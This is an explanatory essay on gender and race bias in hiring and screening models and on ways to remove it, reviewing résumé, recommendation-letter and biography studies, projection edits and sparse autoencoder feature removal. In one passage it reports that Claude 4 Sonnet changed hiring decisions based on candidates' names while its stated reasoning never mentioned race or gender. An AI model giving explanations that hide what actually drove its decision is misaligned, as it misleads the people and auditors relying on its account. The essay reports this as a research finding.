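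In the Japanese results, the models favoured women as nurses, secretaries, doctors and finance managers. Stereotypes about particular jobs don't explain this well, because they should have led the models to favour men as doctors and finance managers. The standardised effect was also smaller for nurses (0.171) than for doctors (0.220). Other context can matter. Keita and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the employer produced gaps in favour of women and Black candidates.

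The three résumé experiments measured only outputs, so they can't show that one gender feature affects both hiring and pay. A model could instead have learned separate associations for individual names. Researchers could test this by changing the likely-gender direction in a single model while keeping the résumé the same. If the hiring score and the salary then moved in opposite directions, as they do when the name changes, the two effects would probably share a cause.

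## What happens when an unwanted feature is removed

If training builds unwanted detectors because they reduce the remaining error, deleting applicants' names should do little to prevent a gender detector while the rest of the application still reveals gender. Breaking the link between gender and the training labels should do more. Editing a feature inside a trained network should change the network's decisions only if they depend on that feature.

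### Deleting names and pronouns

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) tested the first prediction on 709,000 résumés from eight US IT firms. Because men and women often have different jobs, which would make gender easy to guess, the researchers paired each man's résumé with one from a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés. They trained classifiers to predict the applicant's gender and measured the AUC (0.5 is chance) as they removed more and more of the text.

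| Removed so far | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word weights | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word weights | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" and "sorority" | Word weights | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word weights | 0.75 |
| The same | Transformer | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing tokens | Transformer | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing tokens | Transformer | 0.64 |
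| Also the 40,000 most revealing tokens | Transformer | 0.54 |

The transformer recovered most of the information the simpler classifier lost through the deletions. Its most useful clues included "eagle" and "scout" for men, and "grace" and "hopper" for women, the latter pair presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing.

As with the weak units in the face network, no single clue has to be strong. If each of 100 independent clues is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If half of the clues are deleted, the majority is still right about 76% of the time.

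The last three rows probably overstate how well deletion works, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the transformer after removing the tokens. A new classifier could learn to rely on whatever clues were left.

They also trained a screening model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its performance did not suffer until the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.7. It then declined, and the model was useless once gender was completely hidden. This may be partly because the model was trained on full résumés but tested on ones with parts deleted. They did not measure whether the deletions made the model's recommendations more equal for men and women.

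Deleting a feature also leaves the training labels unchanged. The gap of 24 hires in the earlier example would remain, and any remaining word that is more common among women could help close it. This is why Amazon could not guarantee a neutral tool by editing particular terms. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research that found commercial hiring tools could produce unequal outcomes without protected attributes in the input.

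Some kinds of text reveal much less. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical residency programme. With pronouns and titles left in, a small transformer called DistilBERT predicted the applicant's gender almost perfectly. The researchers then changed every explicitly male word to its female equivalent, so that all the applicants became "she", and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell to 63%, below the 69% it would have scored by always answering "male". A fairer measure, the average of its accuracy on women and its accuracy on men, was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

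The researchers next masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that best distinguished the groups, such as "delightful" and "humanitarian" for women and "humble" and "combat" for men. After retraining, DistilBERT still averaged 56–57%, and a larger model, RoBERTa, went from 55% to 54% or 57%, depending on how the words were chosen. With only about 900 letters in the test set, these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 2 had the largest drop, from 56% to 50%, but its other scores show that this was only because it had begun to answer "male" nearly every time. The study had no data on which applicants the programme accepted, so it can't show whether the remaining clues affect decisions.

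### Penalising predictable gender

Designers can add a penalty to the loss whenever a hidden layer reveals gender, instead of deleting clues to it. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, using 24,000 artificial applications. Each had a short biography, a list of qualifications, a correct score that ignored gender, and a biased score that was lowered for women. The language model BERT converted the biography to numbers, and a small network combined these with the qualifications to predict the score.

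For the deletion approach, the researchers found the tokens with the most influence on the biased model's scores. They masked names and gendered words such as "husband", then retrained the network. For the penalty, they attached a second classifier to a hidden layer. This classifier learned to predict gender while the main network learned to make it fail, by reducing:

error in the score + λ × information about gender in the hidden layer

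The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used each model to shortlist 500 candidates, then counted how many of the candidates with the best correct scores were on each shortlist.

| Training | Women on the shortlist | Best candidates included |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 51.4% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% |
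| Biased scores, with the penalty | 45.8% | 83.0% |

Both methods removed most of the bias and improved the choice of candidates. Masking probably worked better here than the résumé study suggests because the biographies were short and most of what determined the correct score was in the separate list of qualifications. Masking could therefore remove many words without removing much relevant information.

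The network still held information about gender after the penalty was applied. When the researchers mapped the hidden layer's activations, men and women formed separate groups within each occupational sector. Oddly, this model chose better candidates than the one trained on correct scores, which had no bias to remove. The penalty may have improved training in an unrelated way, such as by making the network less likely to memorise examples.

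### Balancing the examples

If gender no longer predicts the answer in the training data, using it doesn't make the model more accurate in training. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov tested this on the Bias in Bios biographies in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). They trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from four versions of the data and measured how easily a probe could read gender from the model. They also calculated the same correlation as De-Arteaga and colleagues, between the share of women in an occupation and how well the model recognised women in that occupation relative to men.

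| Training data | Ease of reading gender | Correlation | Correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Deleting words made gender much harder to read but barely changed the correlation. Dropping examples until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men did the opposite. Repeating examples to reach the same balance hardly reduced the correlation and made gender easier to read.

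When the researchers retrained only the final layer of the model trained on fewer examples, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70 (last column). Balancing had mainly changed how the final layer used gender information, which the layers below still held. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. They treat readable gender information as a warning that the bias could return, which is reasonable, although even a RoBERTa model with random weights scored 5.61.

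### Retraining only the last layer

If a new last layer can bring a bias back, it should also be able to remove one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network the usual way, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer. The other layers stay fixed, so the method can work only if they already contain the wanted features.

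To check for those features, the researchers trained a network on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The network was right 73.8% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the harder type of bird was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained without backgrounds. A network trained only on birds with the expected backgrounds was right 38.4% of the time on the hardest combination, but 94% of the time on the harder type of bird against grey. Both networks represented the birds well, but their last layers gave the background too much weight. However, the networks had already learned from ImageNet, so the bird features may have come from there.

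The method also worked when gender was the shortcut. The task was to tell blond hair from other colours in celebrity photographs, and blond men made up only 1% of the data. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%, because gender helps to predict hair colour in these photographs. A method that reweights the examples throughout training did about as well, with 88.9% for the worst group and 92.9% on average, but it needs gender labels for the whole training set. Retraining the last layer doesn't change the layers below, so gender can be read from them as easily as before.

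These findings qualify earlier experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks appeared to ignore every feature but the simplest. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with pictures that paired an easy digit with a harder image. When the digit always predicted the answer in training, the networks got every picture wrong in at least one of the groups where the two conflicted. Yet a new classifier could often detect the harder feature from the last convolutional layer. It was less successful when the harder images were cars and trucks, so a strong shortcut can still prevent a network from learning the harder feature well.

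Retraining the last layer also only partly reduces a network's reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted photographs, the share of its answers that matched shape on images with conflicting shape and texture rose from 21% to 34%. This was far short of the 81% for a network trained entirely on the repainted photographs. The original network had learned some shape features, but not all those a shape-based classifier needs.

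In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method sometimes helps even when the new examples aren't fully balanced. They found that the improvement came mainly from the new examples being better balanced than the old ones, and that retraining did not help when the balance was the same. This supports the explanation that networks use the shortcut because of the correlation in the data.

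*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that very few balanced examples may be available when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy but remained vulnerable to shortcuts. In hiring, balancing the numbers of men and women among hired and rejected applicants doesn't correct the firm's decisions, so a woman it wrongly rejected still counts as a correct rejection.

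### Projecting out a direction

Researchers can also edit the activations while the network runs, without changing the weights. To find the direction to edit, they subtract the average activations for texts about men from those for texts about women, much as Fuentes and Mueller did for experts and beginners. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (5, 5) for women and (2, 1) for men. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

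Along this direction, the average for women reads 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and the average for men reads 2. The midpoint, b, is 4.5. The edit works like amnesic probing, except that it moves the reading for every list of activations, h, to that midpoint instead of to zero:

h′ = h − (h·u − b) u

Suppose a résumé with the name Maria produces (6, 3), a reading of 6, and the same résumé with the name Thomas produces (3, −1), a reading of 1. The edit changes both readings to 4.5. It subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) from Maria's values and adds 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to Thomas's, so later layers receive (5.1, 1.8) for both applicants. Setting both readings to zero would also make the values equal, but it would move them far from those that normally occur in the network.

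The edit works perfectly here because the two names differ only along u. If Thomas had produced (3.8, −1.6), the reading would still be 1, but the edited result would be (5.9, 1.2). A new probe could then use the remaining difference to tell Thomas from Maria.

*Null It Out* (2020) therefore trains a classifier for gender, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear classifier does well. Each round removes a dimension that may also carry useful information. In the two-neuron example, a second round would leave nothing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between averages protected gender about as well as 35 repeated projections, and disturbed the other relationships between words less. Both methods guard only against linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) guides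 the edits with a nonlinear probe, so it can target information that no single direction captures.

Removing a direction that works well for one purpose may also leave in place the clues that matter for another. Parasurama and Sedoc predicted applicants' gender using word embeddings from which earlier researchers had removed a gender direction. The AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

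*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that such an edit can change hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, four open models recommended Black and White candidates at rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points.

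The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. When they used Meta's details, the gap for the model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Commercial models also developed gaps. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

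The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning contained no mention of race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial texts. They scaled each direction to account for how much individual neurons normally vary, then moved the activations to the midpoint along it at every token and in every layer of the four open models. The gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 point in most cases and were always below 2.5 points.

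The edit also reduced a bias that deleting names would not remove. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced the gap, even though its directions came from texts that did not rely on colleges. A college also indicates things such as prestige and region, but because a race direction found elsewhere removed much of the effect, the models were probably inferring race from the college and using it to judge candidates.

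After the removal, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the readings to zero instead of the midpoint had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With simple prompts, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, but with realistic ones, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that is hard to accept for a rise this large. Closing an 11-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower rate would increase the average by only 5.5 points. The edit probably changed something else about how this model judges candidates.

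The researchers did not test whether a probe could still detect gender or race after the edit. They wanted to stop these attributes from affecting decisions, not to remove them entirely, and the model may still associate nurses with women.

### Removing features by hand

All the methods that change training or activations require knowing in advance that gender is the problem, and most also require data labelled by gender. The method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* requires neither. The paper tested it on a classifier trained on biographies from Bias in Bios in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could not learn from the labels whether to detect profession or gender.

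The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. They then set those 55 to zero. The classifier's answers on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses changed as follows:

| Classifier | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
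|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender, but features for profession were also available. Removing the gender features improved its accuracy. Retraining on the biased data didn't make the classifier rely on gender again, even though gender still predicted every label. Once the researchers had removed the features that made gender easiest to detect, the profession features were evidently a better way to reduce the error.

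Single neurons did not work nearly as well. The researchers could interpret almost none of them, so they couldn't judge which to remove. When they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, the answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

The figures for gender describe the classifier's answers, so they don't show whether a probe could still read gender from the model. The test also involved only two professions and a very small language model, with 70 million weights. The autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect an unwanted feature there. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for the subject improved accuracy on profession by a further 1.7%, which suggests the original ones missed something relevant.

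### The objection to blindness

Some critics object to removing gender even when the method works, partly because unequal treatment becomes harder to detect. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' hiring rates is a sign of possible discrimination. In the experiment by Peña and colleagues, the ratio of women to men on the shortlist was 0.44 for the biased model and 0.97 after masking. A firm that had deleted gender from all its records could not have calculated either number.

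Removing gender can also prevent a model from correcting biased ratings. Suppose referees rate women half a point lower than equally good men. A model with access to the applicant's gender could add half a point to the women's ratings, but without it, the model will pass the difference on to its scores.

Alexander and colleagues argue that removing every clue to gender can also remove evidence of a person's achievements and experience, such as having led a women's organisation. They worry that employers might use such methods instead of changing how they treat people.

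The usual reply to the first point is that a firm can keep gender out of the model's decisions but store it separately for audits. Parasurama and Sedoc go further and recommend constraints that explicitly take gender into account, because they could not hide gender completely without ruining the screening model. LinkedIn, for example, has adjusted its search results for recruiters so that each list has a certain gender distribution. Parasurama and Sedoc think a firm could use such constraints and also remove gendered words.

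A firm that stores gender for audits still has to decide whether to use it to correct scores. Karvonen and Marks, in one of the instructions they gave their models, warned that favouring any group risks replacing one bias with another. Supporters of correction can answer that a score is already unequal if it rests on unfair ratings. The dispute is partly about values, but it also depends on evidence. Adding half a point makes the scores fairer only if the referees underrate women by about that much, and a firm can't estimate the difference without records of gender and some independent measure of how good the applicants are.
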